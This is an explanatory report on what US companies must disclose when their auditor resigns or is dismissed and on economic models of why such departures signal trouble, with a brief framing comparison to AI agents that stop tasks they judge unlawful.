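# Auditor resignations and disclosed disagreements as market signals, and what they suggest for AI agents that withdraw

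## What does an auditor do, and what does it mean for one to leave?

An auditor is an outside accounting firm that examines a company's financial statements and gives a written opinion on whether they are fair. Public companies in the United States must have one, and must announce within days when the relationship ends. Investors tend to read the announcement with some suspicion, because the auditor has seen books that they have not. Researchers can test whether that suspicion is sound against share prices and later events. The answer also bears on the newer question of what to conclude when an AI system stops work, saying that continuing would be unlawful or wrong.

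### Who writes the accounts and who checks them

A company's management prepares its financial statements, which consist of the balance sheet, income statement, cash-flow statement and accompanying notes. In the United States, management must follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). The auditor then tests the statements. *All About Auditors* (2002), an investor guide from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, lists the usual methods: inspecting records, observing, asking questions and seeking confirmations, for instance by writing to a customer to ask whether it owes the amount in the ledger. Auditors check samples rather than every transaction. If an auditor cannot conclude that the statements are fair, it must either get the company to change them or decline to issue the standard report.

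The company pays for the audit, but the opinion is mainly for people outside the company, which creates a potential conflict of interest. US law limits this conflict by putting the audit committee, a small group of directors, in charge of the auditor instead of the executives. The committee must appoint, pay and oversee the auditor, according to *Governance Considerations for Replacing External Auditors* (2026), a guide by the law firm Debevoise. Most companies also ask shareholders to ratify the choice, though US law doesn't require it. The auditor must be independent of the company, so it may not audit its own work, act as management or advocate for the company. Paul Munter, then the SEC's chief accountant, reminded audit firms in February 2024 that their ultimate responsibility is to investors, as the legal-training body PLI reported.

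Congress created a second regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to oversee the audits of public companies. The board sets auditing standards and inspects audit firms. A firm must register with the board before it can audit public companies, and the board can revoke that registration. *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported the largest mass revocation in the board's history, in November 2026.

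### Clean and qualified opinions

An audit usually ends in an unqualified opinion, commonly called a clean one. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, the auditing standard for such reports, this means that the financial statements are fair "in all material respects". "Material" means roughly "important enough to matter to a reasonable investor".

In a qualified opinion, the auditor states that the financial statements are fair except for a particular matter. An example in PCAOB's *AS 3105*, the companion standard, concerns a company that has left certain lease obligations out of its property and its debt. The auditor names the omission, gives its effect in dollars where it can, and otherwise approves the accounts. An auditor may also qualify its opinion because it could not get evidence about something, such as an investment in a foreign affiliate. The two harsher outcomes are an adverse opinion,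 in which the auditor states that the accounts as a whole are not fair, and a disclaimer, in which it declines to give any opinion.

In principle, an auditor that disagrees with management can choose from several grades of audit opinion to show how serious the disagreement is. For US public companies, most of these are not a practical option. Under the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), the agency's staff treat an annual report with a qualified, adverse or disclaimed opinion as substantially deficient and late, with rare waivers. The company therefore needs a clean opinion, though the SEC accepts one with an added paragraph expressing substantial doubt that the company will survive. If the auditor will not give a clean opinion, one side has to yield or the two have to part. Outsiders watch departures in large part because a dispute that would otherwise appear in the audit report may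 end in a change of auditor instead.

A clean opinion does not guarantee that a company's finances are sound. BDO USA gave one to the car-parts supplier First Brands six months before the company collapsed because of transactions that had hidden more than $10 billion of debt, according to Bloomberg Tax's *High-Profile Frauds Renew Spotlight on Audit Firm Failures*. BDO defended its audit and denied knowing about the off-book financing.

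### Three ways to part

An auditor change is any end of the relationship between a company and its outside auditor, whoever ended it. The company reports it to the SEC under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the form for prompt news of major events, and must state which of three things happened:

- the auditor resigned;
- the auditor declined to stand for reappointment, which usually means that it finishes the current audit and does not take on the next;
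- the company dismissed the auditor.

Declining to stand for reappointment is a quieter way of resigning, and "resignation" here covers both unless the difference matters. Dismissals are much more common. Companies initiated 140 of the 175 departures in the second quarter of 2026, according to the data firm Ideagen's *Auditor changes roundup* (2026).

The labels are probably less firm than they look. An auditor that sees a dismissal coming can resign first, and a company can dismiss an auditor that has made clear it wants to leave. When the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, asked companies in 2007 how their last auditor change had begun, its questionnaire included "mutual decision" as an answer, which is not one of the SEC's three categories.

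### Why most changes mean little

About one in nine public companies changes auditor in an average year, based on figures in PCAOB's *Data Points* (2025). They generally do so for routine reasons, either to pay lower fees or because they have gone private, been acquired or outgrown their audit firm, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the blogger professorelam reposted in *EY's AuditClean Up* (2025).

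Companies' own explanations are similar, though less tidy. The survey behind GAO (2008) drew 406 usable responses from public companies, about 160 of which had changed auditor since 2003. Those companies could give more than one reason for the change (Q8). An estimated 36.4% wanted lower fees, with a margin of about eight points either way, and 23.0% wanted more technical skill. The most common of these reasons, wanting a better working relationship, was also the vaguest. It was given by 40.2% of all companies that had changed auditor and 67.0% of the large ones. It could mean that a partner was slow to return calls or that there was a bitter argument over when to book revenue, and the survey results don't distinguish between the two. The auditor had resigned or declined to stand for reappointment at 21.7% of companies, including 28.6% of small ones and 4.4% of large ones.

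Many changes start on the auditor's side, for reasons that have nothing to do with the client:

- **Mergers.** When one audit firm absorbs another, the clients formally get a new auditor even if the same people turn up to do the work. In Ideagen's *Auditor changes roundup* for 2025, 152 of the 168 clients that CBIZ gained had come from Marcum, whose audit business it had bought.
- **Staffing.** Foley, in *Midsized US accounting firms retreat from public company audits*, described an audit firm that resigned "due to its own resource constraints". Another mid-sized firm, Armanino, decided to give up public-company audits entirely, as the trade site behind Going Concern's *CONFIRMED* learned from an internal email.
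- **Discipline.** In May 2024 the SEC permanently shut down the audit firm BF Borgers, whose deficient work had reached more than 1,500 filings by the SEC's count. Its clients had to find a replacement and file the usual notice, as a staff statement from the SEC (2024) explained.

Other cases are harder to classify. Ernst & Young shed clients after inspectors found fault with more than a third of the audits they reviewed, and *EY Shrinks Roster of Audit Clients in Bid to Improve Performance* (Bloomberg Government, 2024) reports that the firm called the reduction intentional. Audit firms do drop clients that have become too risky, so a particular client may have gone because its accounts made somebody nervous. But it may also have gone because it was small or far from the firm's other work, and outsiders can't tell which reason applied.

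### What investors are afraid of

The outcome investors most often have in mind is a restatement, a correction of financial statements the company has already published. Munter (2022), in *Assessing Materiality*, distinguished two kinds. In a "Big R" restatement, the error was material to the old statements, so the company must correct and reissue them and announce under Item 4.02 of Form 8-K that readers can no longer rely on the earlier version. In a "little r" restatement, the error was too small to matter in the old statements but would distort the current ones, so the company revises the earlier figures alongside this year's. Choosing between them takes judgement, and Munter complained that some companies' analyses seemed to lean towards avoiding a Big R.

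A related worry is weak internal controls, the routines that keep mistakes and fraud out of the accounts, such as a rule that whoever approves a payment cannot also send it. If a flaw is serious enough to count as a "material weakness", the company must disclose it to investors, whereas a lesser "significant deficiency" need only be reported to the audit committee. The classification depends on what could go wrong as well as what has, so a company can have a material weakness without any material error in its accounts.

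Companies may also change auditors to get a more favourable audit opinion, which is known as opinion shopping. Because the SEC does not accept qualified opinions, a company in dispute with its auditor has an obvious motive to try it. Fusco wrote in *Is it time to revise 8-K rules on auditor changes?* that people had for decades generally assumed that companies changed auditors for this reason or to escape some other problem, and argued that the assumption was often unfair. A company's motive is hard to infer from its conduct. Bloomberg Tax's *Auditor-Hopping Is Rare, but 13 Small Companies Defy the Trend* (2024) identified thirteen companies that had each hired and fired auditors more than seven times in ten years, all with shares trading below a dollar. A company with that record could have been looking for a compliant auditor, or it could have been unable to pay its bills.

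### Two ways to measure a signal

Researchers who want to know whether an auditor change tells investors anything often look at the share price. Prices move every day for reasons unconnected with the company, so the useful figure is the abnormal return, the part of the change that general market movement does not explain. In the simplest case:

Share price that day: −5%. Market that day: −1%.
Abnormal return: −5% − (−1%) = −4%.

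The subtraction assumes that the share normally moves one for one with the market. If past prices show that it usually moves 1.5% for each 1% the market moves, the market accounts for 1.5 points of the fall and the abnormal return is −3.5%. A single company's figure is still quite noisy because other news may have arrived on the same day, so studies average over many companies.

The other measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a signal appears when there is a problem than when there is none. Suppose a kitchen smoke alarm sounds on 90% of days with a fire and on 3% of days without one, mostly because of burnt toast. Its likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 3, or 30. If the ratio were 1, the alarm would sound equally often with or without a fire, and the household would learn nothing from hearing it.

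Multiplying the ratio by the odds before the signal gives the odds after it. If a fire breaks out on one day in a thousand, the odds before the alarm are 1 to 999. After the alarm they are 30 to 999, a probability of about 3%, so even with a good alarm the cause is nearly always toast. Auditor changes have the same problem. Each change made because of fees or a merger adds to the number of healthy companies that send the signal, which lowers the ratio towards 1.

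### AI agents that stop work

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps using tools and accounts. One might, for example, pay a building firm's suppliers. The firm is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. An overseer is anyone entitled to supervise the agent, such as the firm that deployed it, the developer that built it or a regulator. A counterparty is a person, company or other AI agent that deals with the agent from outside, such as a supplier waiting for payment. A withdrawal is a decision to stop a task, or to refuse to continue it, because continuing would be wrong or unlawful. The agent withdraws if, for example, it finds invoices for work that nobody did and stops paying because it judges that continuing would assist a fraud. A crash or an exhausted budget would also stop the payments, but would not count as a withdrawal.

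Auditors and AI agents are alike in a limited way. Both may have information that outsiders lack and may stop work because of it, and outsiders see that the work has stopped before they learn why, if they ever do. But an auditor is a licensed firm that can lose its registration, clients and reputation, and investors can sue it over an opinion that a company used in selling shares. An AI agent has no licence to lose and no money of its own to pay damages. The law also built the auditor's role around informing third parties, while an agent ordinarily works for its principal, often in confidence, and owes no opinion to the supplier being paid.

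## What must a US company disclose when its auditor leaves?

Most of what outsiders learn about an auditor's departure comes from the company the auditor left. Item 4.01 of Form 8-K sets when the company must file, and Item 304 of the SEC's *Regulation S-K*, which covers the parts of a filing outside the financial statements, sets what it must include. The company must disclose who ended the relationship, what the two sides disagreed about and what the auditor had warned of, and it must ask the auditor whether it agrees with that account. The company may give a reason for the change but doesn't have to.

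### The deadline

The company must file a Form 8-K within four business days after the event. *Business Beats Basics Chapter 19 8K* (2024), a guide for reporters from the Reynolds Center for Business Journalism, defines business days as weekdays other than federal holidays and adds that companies sometimes miss the deadline. FindLaw's *SEC Accelerates and Expands Reporting of Significant Events on Form 8-K* explains that companies cannot extend it with the usual notice of late filing. Many other events that fall just before the annual report is due can be disclosed in that report instead, but the SEC's staff don't allow this for auditor changes because they watch them closely, according to PLI's *The Mysteries of Form 10-K Item 9 and Reporting Auditor Changes*.

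The old auditor's departure and the new auditor's arrival are separate events, each with its own four-day filing deadline. The law firm Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure* notes that a company may report both in one filing if they fall close together. Replacing one firm with an affiliated firm in another country also counts as a change if the two are different legal entities. The departure of a firm that audits only a significant subsidiary counts too, if the main auditor stated in its report that it relied on that firm's work.

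When an auditor declines to stand for reappointment, the company's filing deadline starts running when the auditor tells it so, even if the auditor goes on to finish the current audit. The company may have to amend its filing when the audit is over, because a new dispute could arise in the last few weeks. Cooley gives similar advice for an auditor dismissed mid-audit, and suggests saying in the original filing that an amendment will follow.

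### What the company must state

The company must give the date and say whether the auditor "resigned", "declined to stand for re-election" or was "dismissed". The SEC's staff manual requires one of these terms, which come from the rule itself, so a phrase like "parted ways" is not acceptable. If the auditor left because the PCAOB had revoked its registration, the company must also disclose the revocation, because the SEC's staff consider it necessary for understanding the term used.

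The company must also describe any adverse, disclaimed, qualified or modified opinion in the auditor's reports for the past two years. The most likely item to disclose is a paragraph expressing substantial doubt that the company will survive, which SEC staff count as a modification.

The company must also state whether its audit committee, or the full board if there is no committee, recommended or approved the decision to change auditors. Since the law already puts the committee in charge of hiring the auditor, investors learn little from hearing that it did, and would learn more if the company reported that it had done neither.

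The questions about disagreements and warnings cover the two most recent fiscal years and the "subsequent interim period", which the SEC's staff define as running from the end of the last fiscal year to the date of the departure. For a company whose fiscal year ends on 31 December, the period covered starts on 1 January 2024 if the auditor leaves in 2026. It lasts just over two years if the departure is on 15 January and nearly three if it is on 30 November.

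### What counts as a disagreement

A disagreement is a difference of opinion about accounting principles or practices, disclosure in the financial statements, or the scope or procedure of the audit. It must be serious enough that the auditor would have referred to the subject in its audit report if the matter had not been resolved to its satisfaction. Disputes about fees don't count.

In other respects, the definition of "disagreement" is broader than the everyday word. Under the SEC's instructions to Item 304, a difference of opinion is enough, even if nobody argued. A spoken statement from the auditor's partner in charge is generally enough to establish one. A disagreement also counts if the auditor got its way. Suppose a company books a large sale in December, the auditor concludes that it belongs in January, and the company gives in. The accounts are then correct and the auditor issues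 a clean opinion, but if the auditor leaves that summer, the company must still disclose the disagreement. Cooley's summary mentions only "unresolved" differences here, so a company that relied on it alone might wrongly omit the disagreement over the December sale.

To count as a disagreement, the difference must arise at what the rule calls the decision-making level, between the people responsible for the company's financial statements and those responsible for the audit report. A dispute between a junior auditor and a bookkeeper over an invoice doesn't count. The definition also excludes initial differences that were based on incomplete facts and ended when the auditor got the rest. If the auditor in the example had changed its mind on seeing a delivery note dated 29 December, the company would have nothing to report.

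That exception is reasonable, but companies can interpret it in their own favor. Somebody usually produces another document before an accounting dispute ends, and the company can then say that the document resolved it. The test of seriousness is also hypothetical, because it depends on what the auditor would have written in its report if the company had refused to give way.

For each disagreement, the company must describe the subject and state whether the audit committee or board discussed it with the auditor. It must also state whether it has authorised the old auditor to fully answer the new auditor's questions about the subject. If it has imposed limits, it must describe them and give its reason. If there were no disagreements, the company must say so.

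### Four warnings that count without a disagreement

An auditor may warn a company of a problem without any difference of opinion following. Management might agree with the warning, or the auditor might be gone before anyone replies. Item 304 therefore lists four "reportable events", which the company must disclose in the same detail as a disagreement. Each consists of the auditor having told the company one of the following:

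1. The company doesn't have the internal controls it needs to produce reliable financial statements.
2. The auditor has learned something that leaves it unable to rely on what management tells it, or unwilling to be associated with management's financial statements.
3. The auditor needs to expand the audit significantly, or has found information that further investigation might turn into a serious problem. "Serious" here means that it could materially affect past or coming statements, or destroy the auditor's willingness to rely on management. The event is reportable if the auditor then didn't do the extra work, because it left or for any other reason.
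4. The auditor has concluded that information it found materially affects the fairness or reliability of past or coming statements, and the matter was still unresolved when it left.

A company must therefore disclose its auditor's firm conclusions and any suspicions the auditor had no time to pursue. Otherwise, it could avoid disclosure by dismissing the auditor early enough.

A material weakness in internal controls is a reportable event, but a significant deficiency on its own is not, according to SEC staff answers summarised by Posner (2011) in *NEW C&DIs re Changes in Accountants and Related Disclosure*. The staff add that a company must still disclose a material weakness that it repaired before the auditor left.

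All four reportable events depend on the auditor having raised the issue with the company. If an auditor resigns over a suspicion it never mentioned, there is no reportable event, so an auditor that wants to leave quietly can simply not mention it. Readers can't infer much from an absence of reportable events for another reason too. Cooley notes that a company without any doesn't have to say so, which means an honest filing with nothing to report looks the same as one that has left something out.

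### The old auditor's letter

The company writes the account of its auditor's departure and has an interest in making it bland, so Item 304 gives the auditor a chance to contradict it. The company must send the auditor a copy of its disclosures no later than the day it files them. It must also ask the auditor for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees with the company's statements and, if not, where it disagrees. The company must then publish the letter as an exhibit to its filing.

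If the auditor's letter isn't ready on the filing day, the company must ask for it as promptly as possible so it can file the letter within ten business days of the original report. Once the letter arrives, the company must file it within two business days, even if the ten-day period ends later. An auditor that needs more time may send an interim letter naming its main concerns, and the company must file that within two business days too. If the company later amends its account for any reason, it needs a new letter about the amended version, according to the SEC's manual.

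Item 304 requires the company to ask for the letter, but the auditor doesn't have to write one. The SEC's staff have stated since 2008 that if the auditor declines, the company must disclose that. Investors then know that the auditor would not confirm the company's account, but not whether it objected to the account, feared a lawsuit or was owed money.

Even a letter of full agreement confirms only what the company has stated. If the company writes only that its auditor resigned and that there were no disagreements, the auditor can agree without saying why it left or whether it was happy with the client.

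The auditor gets a second chance to respond if the company repeats the disclosure in its annual report to shareholders or its proxy statement, the document it sends them before they vote. An auditor that considers the disclosure incorrect or incomplete may submit a statement, ordinarily of no more than 200 words, within ten business days for inclusion in the same document. Under the SEC's *Rule 10A-1*, any notice that the law requires an auditor to give the SEC about illegal acts at a client does not replace the letters.

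### What the new auditor must disclose and ask

To expose opinion shopping, Item 304 requires a company to disclose certain earlier conversations with its new auditor. The rule covers conversations in the same look-back period, up to when the company hired the auditor, including any that someone else had on the company's behalf.

The company must disclose two kinds of consultation with the new auditor. The first concerns how accounting principles apply to a specific completed or proposed transaction, or what type of opinion the new auditor might give. The company must disclose this kind if the new auditor provided a written report, or gave oral advice that the new auditor concluded was an important factor in the company's decision. The second concerns anything that was the subject of a disagreement or reportable event with the old auditor, and the company must disclose it however casual the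 advice was.

The company must then identify the issues, describe the new auditor's views and attach any that it received in writing. It must also state whether it consulted the old auditor about them and, if so, summarise the reply. The company must let the new auditor review the disclosure before filing it, and the new auditor may write its own letter to the SEC to correct or clarify it. These rules don't stop a company from seeking a second opinion or hiring the firm that gave the answer it wanted.

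The new auditor has duties of its own under AS 2610, the PCAOB's standard on communication between old and new auditors. It may not accept the engagement until it has questioned its predecessor and weighed the replies. The standard lists what to ask about, including:

- management's integrity;
- disagreements over accounting or audit procedures;
- what the old auditor told the audit committee about fraud, illegal acts and internal controls;
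- why the old auditor thinks the change happened.

The list goes further than the public filing, since it includes the reason for the change. But auditors owe their clients confidentiality, so the new auditor must get the company's permission before talking to the old one. If the company refuses or sets limits, the new auditor has to ask why and consider what that implies about taking the job. The old auditor should respond promptly and fully. If it limits its answer, for instance because of threatened litigation, it must say so.

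A new auditor may therefore learn much that investors never do. Investors see the company's statement about whether it has let the old auditor speak freely to the new one about any disagreement or reportable event. They can also see whether another firm was willing to take the company on. That is some evidence about the company, though firms differ in how much risk they will accept.

### A worked example

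Larkfield Tools is an invented company whose fiscal year ends in December. In February 2025 its auditor, Moss & Pike, objected to how Larkfield had recorded revenue from a distributor, and Larkfield changed the figure. In September 2026 the lead audit partner telephoned Larkfield's finance director to say that the firm could no longer rely on what management told it about inventory. Moss & Pike resigned on Monday 5 October 2026. The look-back period runs from 1 January 2024 to that day, so it covers both episodes.

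| Date in 2026 | What happens | Effect on the deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 5 October | Moss & Pike resigns | Larkfield has four business days to file |
| Fri 9 October | Larkfield files its Form 8-K and sends Moss & Pike a copy. It reports the resignation and the revenue disagreement but leaves out the telephone call | This is the last permitted day. Ten business days for the letter now begin |
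| Mon 12 October | Columbus Day | A federal holiday, so it doesn't count |
| Tue 20 October | The auditor's letter arrives. Moss & Pike agrees about the revenue but objects that Larkfield has omitted the September warning | Larkfield has two business days to file the letter |
| Thu 22 October | Larkfield files the letter as an exhibit to an amended Form 8-K | The ten-day period would have run until Monday 26 October |
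| Mon 16 November | Larkfield hires a new auditor | A new four-day period begins |
| Fri 20 November | Larkfield reports the hiring and any relevant consultations beforehand | This is the last permitted day |

Larkfield was right to report the revenue dispute, because a disagreement must be disclosed even if it has been settled. It should also have reported the September warning, which falls under the second reportable event even though it was given by telephone and the finance director said nothing in reply. If Larkfield now amends its account to include the call, it must ask Moss & Pike for an updated letter.

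The 9 October filing disclosed a resignation and an old disagreement about revenue. The more serious information came out thirteen days later in an exhibit, and only because Moss & Pike chose to write.

### How the rules grew

Before 1975 a company had to file only when it hired a new auditor. If the old one left in April and the company took until September to find a replacement, shareholders might hear nothing during the months when the news would have been most useful to them. Accounting Series Release 165, which the SEC issued in late 1974, closed this gap by requiring companies to file when an auditor left as well. Researchers have used the rule as a test case, beginning with *An Investigation of Securities and Exchange Commission Regulation of Auditor Change Disclosures* (Smith, 1988).

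Within the SEC, the Division of Corporation Finance, which oversees company filings, questioned whether the agency should use disclosure rules to alter the relationship between a company and its auditor. *Disclosure of Auditor-Client Relationships* (Seamons, 1974), a memorandum to one of the commissioners that October, discusses a package of proposals from "Sandy", evidently John C. "Sandy" Burton, the chief accountant. The proposals were intended partly to give auditors more leverage over management. Burton readily admitted that most of them went "to substance not disclosure", which troubled the division because the SEC's traditional job was to make companies tell investors the facts.

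The division proposed that if a company changed auditors after a reported disagreement and later had similar transactions, a footnote to its accounts should show those transactions under the old auditor's preferred method. Seamons at first thought investors might find this confusing. Burton replied that companies in this position had most often changed auditors to get laxer accounting treatment, and that the footnote would leave them little to gain from switching. He expected the rule to work mainly as a deterrent and to apply only in isolated cases.

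A version survives in Item 304. A company must disclose how the old auditor's method would have affected its financial statements if material transactions like the disputed ones occur in the year of the change or the year after, and the company treats them differently from how the old auditor apparently would have. The division was right that this is more than neutral information, because a company has less reason to replace its auditor over a disputed method if it knows it will have to publish that method's effect. The duty to report settled disagreements works the same way, since a company that gives in to its auditor has to disclose the disagreement under Item 304 only if the auditor then leaves.

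But this may be a point in the rules' favour. An auditor whose client can replace it at will can't easily insist on anything, and investors benefit if it can hold out. A stronger objection is that companies and auditors may respond by keeping their differences informal, so that they never count as disagreements. Seamons didn't raise that possibility. He thought the SEC should publish the proposals for comment and examine them closely before adopting them.

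The memorandum also records that Burton wanted new auditors to report whether they had fully discussed the change with their predecessors. The division pointed out that this would not make the predecessors talk, because they had no duty to provide anything. Burton said that former auditors had refused to discuss such matters with him. AS 2610 now directs the old auditor to respond, but the client must still give permission first.

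Later amendments each dealt with something that the earlier rules had missed:

- In 1978 the SEC added the question about the audit committee. Until then, investors could not tell from the filing whether the directors had approved a change or management had simply made it.
- In 1988, in Financial Reporting Release 31, it turned to opinion shopping. It added the disclosures about consulting the new auditor and the list of reportable events, so that a company could no longer keep a warning out of its filing on the ground that nobody had disagreed.
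- In 1989 it cut the time for reporting an auditor change from fifteen calendar days to five business days, and the time for the auditor's letter from thirty days to ten business days.
- In 2004 it overhauled Form 8-K. The new rules took effect on 23 August and were meant to serve a demand in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act for disclosure on "a rapid and current basis", as Mondaq's *Transactional Securities Update July 2004* (2004) explained.

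The 2004 reform greatly sped up disclosure of many corporate events, but it shortened the deadline for reporting auditor changes by only one day, from five business days to four. The larger reduction in that deadline had come fifteen years earlier.

The April 2020 edition of the federal regulations lists March 1989 as the date of the most recent amendment to Item 304. The SEC's two big reporting proposals of May 2026 dealt with other subjects. One would let companies report every six months instead of every quarter. According to DLA Piper (2026), it would make only technical changes to Item 2.02 of Form 8-K, which covers earnings announcements. Morgan Lewis' *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Framework for Exchange Act Issuers* (2026) likewise describes conforming changes to a framework that otherwise stays the same.

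The other proposal, dated 19 May, would sort companies into two main groups and ease the requirements for most of them, according to Computershare's *Recent SEC proposals on reporting climate disclosure document e delivery*. One concession is an exemption from having the auditor attest to the company's internal controls (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Auditors that no longer have to test controls for that attestation may find fewer material weaknesses, and companies would then have fewer reportable events to disclose when those auditors leave.

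## Why might an auditor's departure tell investors something?

An Item 4.01 filing may contain little more than a date and the word "resigned" or "dismissed". Investors can still learn from it if companies with problems change auditors more often than companies without them. Whether they do depends on whether the company or the auditor ends the relationship, what that side knows, and what it loses by doing so. Economists have modelled these choices only occasionally. *The Theory of Auditing Economics* (Ye, 2023), a survey of mathematical research on auditing, lists auditor changes among the subjects on which theory is still limited.

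### When a company gains by switching

Teoh (1992), in *Auditor Independence, Dismissal Threats, and the Market Reaction to Auditor Switches*, started with the company's decision. A qualified opinion costs the company an amount K, perhaps because lenders then charge it more. Changing auditors costs C, such as the time it takes to teach a new firm about the business. The company switches if:

(chance of a clean opinion from a new auditor − chance from the present one) × K > C

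Suppose K is $10 million and C is $2 million. A company that is sure of another qualified opinion from its present auditor will switch only if a new auditor's probability of clearing it is above 0.2, because 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the present auditor has a 0.5 probability of clearing it, the new auditor's probability has to be above 0.7. If the present auditor's probability is 0.8 or more, the company stays, because even a guaranteed clean opinion elsewhere would be worth at most $2 million more, which is the cost of moving.

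US public companies can't normally file accounts with a qualified opinion. For them the arithmetic is the same, but K is better read as the cost of whatever they would face instead, such as a late annual report or a paragraph expressing substantial doubt that the company will survive.

A change of auditor can be good news for investors. Suppose ten companies all received qualified opinions last year, and investors know about everything that has happened since. Four are sound companies that their auditors judged too harshly, and a new auditor would clear each of them with a probability of 0.6. The other six deserved their qualified opinions, and it would clear each of them with a probability of only 0.1. Switching is worth $6 million to each sound company, which is more than it costs, and $1 million to each of the others, which is less, so only the sound companies switch. Investors had put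 the chance that any one company was sound at 40%, and they should raise it when they see that company change auditors. This is Teoh's first case, in which switching is costly, there is no new information, and only the better companies among those with qualified opinions switch.

In the opposite case, switching is free and managers learn something before investors do. Suppose a hundred companies had clean opinions last year, and the managers of ten learn that this year's will be bad. All ten switch auditors, since any chance of a clean opinion elsewhere is worth taking. If nine of the other ninety also switch, to save on fees, then 10 of the 19 companies that switch have a bad opinion coming. For investors, a switch therefore raises the probability of a bad opinion from 10% to about 53%, and the company's share price should fall.

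In the second example, a change of auditor is bad news because of the managers' private forecast. Free switching alone would not make it bad news. If switching had been free in the first example, all ten companies with qualified opinions would have changed auditors, and investors would have learned nothing about which were sound.

Teoh concluded that a fall in the share price alone doesn't show that management pressured the auditor or justify tighter rules. In the second example, the price falls only because investors have worked out what the managers expected. The old auditor was about to give an honest opinion, and the new one may well give the same one.

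Pressure on an auditor can also succeed without leading to a switch. Lei, Zhou and Wang (2020) point out in *Auditor-Client Disagreements, Auditor Resignations, And Audit Fees Charged By Successor Auditors* that an auditor may concede to the client's preferred accounting. The company then keeps its auditor and has no disagreement to disclose. A regulator that judged the amount of pressure by counting switches would miss these cases, which are arguably the worst.

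Tighter rules can also do harm in this model. If new disclosure duties raised the cost of switching from $2 million to $7 million, the four sound companies in the first example would no longer gain by leaving the auditors that had misjudged them. This is a real objection to the SEC's policy of strengthening auditors through disclosure. Its weight depends on how often auditors are wrong and how often companies are, which the model can't determine.

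### When the auditor gains by leaving

A resignation reflects the auditor's calculation rather than the company's. The auditor earns a fee if it stays, but it risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation if the accounts turn out to be wrong. According to DeFond, Lim and Zang (2016), in *Client conservatism and auditor-client contracting*, an auditor can respond to this risk by doing more work, charging a higher fee, or becoming readier to warn that the client may not survive. They expect it to resign only when these measures can't reduce the risk to a tolerable level.

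Their evidence, from 2000 to 2010, fits this account. They compared clients by how conservative their accounting was, meaning how much more readily they recorded bad news than good news. Auditors charged the more conservative clients less. Among companies that changed auditors, moving from the least conservative tenth to the most conservative lowered the probability of a resignation by 21% on one measure and 11% on another. Auditors seem to leave riskier clients more often, but we can't tell from this what any particular auditor suspected.

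An auditor could presumably keep a risky client by charging more, as insurers do with risky drivers, so resignation needs an explanation. *A theory of auditor resignation* (Bockus and Gigler, 1998) treats it as a matter of audit risk and the auditor's liability. One limit on the fee, mentioned by DeFond and colleagues, is what the client is willing to pay. Another is adverse selection, in which a high price tends to drive away the customers who are cheap to serve and keep the expensive ones.

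Suppose an audit costs $1 million to perform. The auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that management is committing fraud, in which case it expects to lose $30 million through lawsuits and lost business. The expected cost of the engagement is therefore 1 + (0.1 × 30) = $4 million, and a fee of $4 million looks sufficient. But an honest company can turn that offer down and hire a firm that doesn't share the suspicion for little more than $1 million. A fraudulent management might accept, since it is paying with the company's money and a new auditor could look more closely at the old balances. If only fraudulent clients accept, the engagement will really cost $31 million, which is $27 million more than the fee.

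Raising the fee to $10 million or $20 million doesn't fix this. A fee of $31 million would cover the loss, but hardly any client would pay that for a $1 million audit, so quoting it amounts to resigning. The fraudulent company might also prefer a new auditor that knows nothing. Then nobody accepts the higher fee, and the relationship ends anyway.

More work may not solve the problem either, because an audit depends partly on management's answers and documents, and managers who are hiding something will supply misleading ones. DeFond and colleagues note that managers' incentives to hold back bad news can damage their relationship with the auditor so badly that the auditor has trouble reducing the risk. This resembles the second reportable event on the SEC's list, in which the auditor can no longer rely on what management says.

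The auditor in the example has good reason to resign even if it sees only a 10% chance of fraud. If its estimate is accurate, nine out of ten companies it leaves on this basis will be honest. Outsiders should therefore treat the resignation as evidence that the auditor saw a risk it couldn't price, not that fraud occurred.

### When a new auditor bids too low

An auditor's private knowledge can also affect a change that looks like an ordinary search for a cheaper audit. Deng, Li and Zhou model such a change in *An Information-Based Theory of Auditor Switching*. A company invites bids from its present auditor and one outside firm, and the lower bid wins, with ties going to the present auditor. The present auditor knows from experience whether complicated affairs or risky accounts will make the audit expensive, while the outside firm knows only how common expensive clients are.

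Suppose a cheap client costs $1 million to audit, an expensive one costs $2 million, and 20% of clients are expensive. The average cost is $1.2 million. If the outside firm always bid that average, the current auditor would match it to keep cheap clients but bid $2 million for expensive ones. The outside firm would therefore win only expensive clients and lose $800,000 on each. Economists call this the winner's curse, because winning is a sign that the bidder has underestimated the cost.

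To protect itself, the outsider varies its bid unpredictably between $1.2 million and $2 million. The present auditor also varies its bid for a cheap client, but always asks $2 million for an expensive one. Under the bidding formulas that Deng and colleagues derive, the outsider wins 80% of the expensive clients and 40% of the cheap ones. Out of 100 clients, 16 of the 20 expensive ones and 32 of the 80 cheap ones switch. A client that switches therefore has a one-in-three chance of being expensive, compared with one in five for all clients.

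The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 40, or 2. It stays at 2 however common expensive clients are. If their share is λ, the outsider wins an expensive client with probability 1 − λ and a cheap one with half that probability, (1 − λ)/2. This is a fairly weak signal, and it is evidence only that the audit is costly to do, which may just mean that the company has many foreign subsidiaries.

A favourable report after a move to a cheaper auditor can have a cause other than opinion shopping (seeking an auditor who will give a favourable opinion), which an investor would naturally suspect. In the model in *An Information-Based Theory of Auditor Switching*, clients that switch pay lower fees on average and are more likely to receive favourable reports than clients that stay. Their reports are more often favourable because companies that switch are disproportionately those whose audits are difficult,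 and auditors of such companies are more likely to approve wrong accounts by mistake.

*Audit Retendering and Mandatory Auditor Rotation* (2019), a working paper with a similar auction, adds investors to the model. They trust a good report less when it comes from a newly hired auditor than from one that kept the job, so they demand a larger share of the company's returns after a switch. The company can't observe the relevant risk and accepts the lowest bid. Its filing might truthfully say that it dismissed its auditor to save money, even though it got the lower price because the old auditor knew about the risk and wouldn't match the bid.

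These auctions resemble some markets more than others. Large listed companies in the UK have had to put their audits out to tender every ten years since 2015, as *Audit Retendering and Mandatory Auditor Rotation* explains. In the numerical example, 48% of the clients switch auditors. Only one in nine US public companies does so in an average year, but most US companies don't hold a tender every year.

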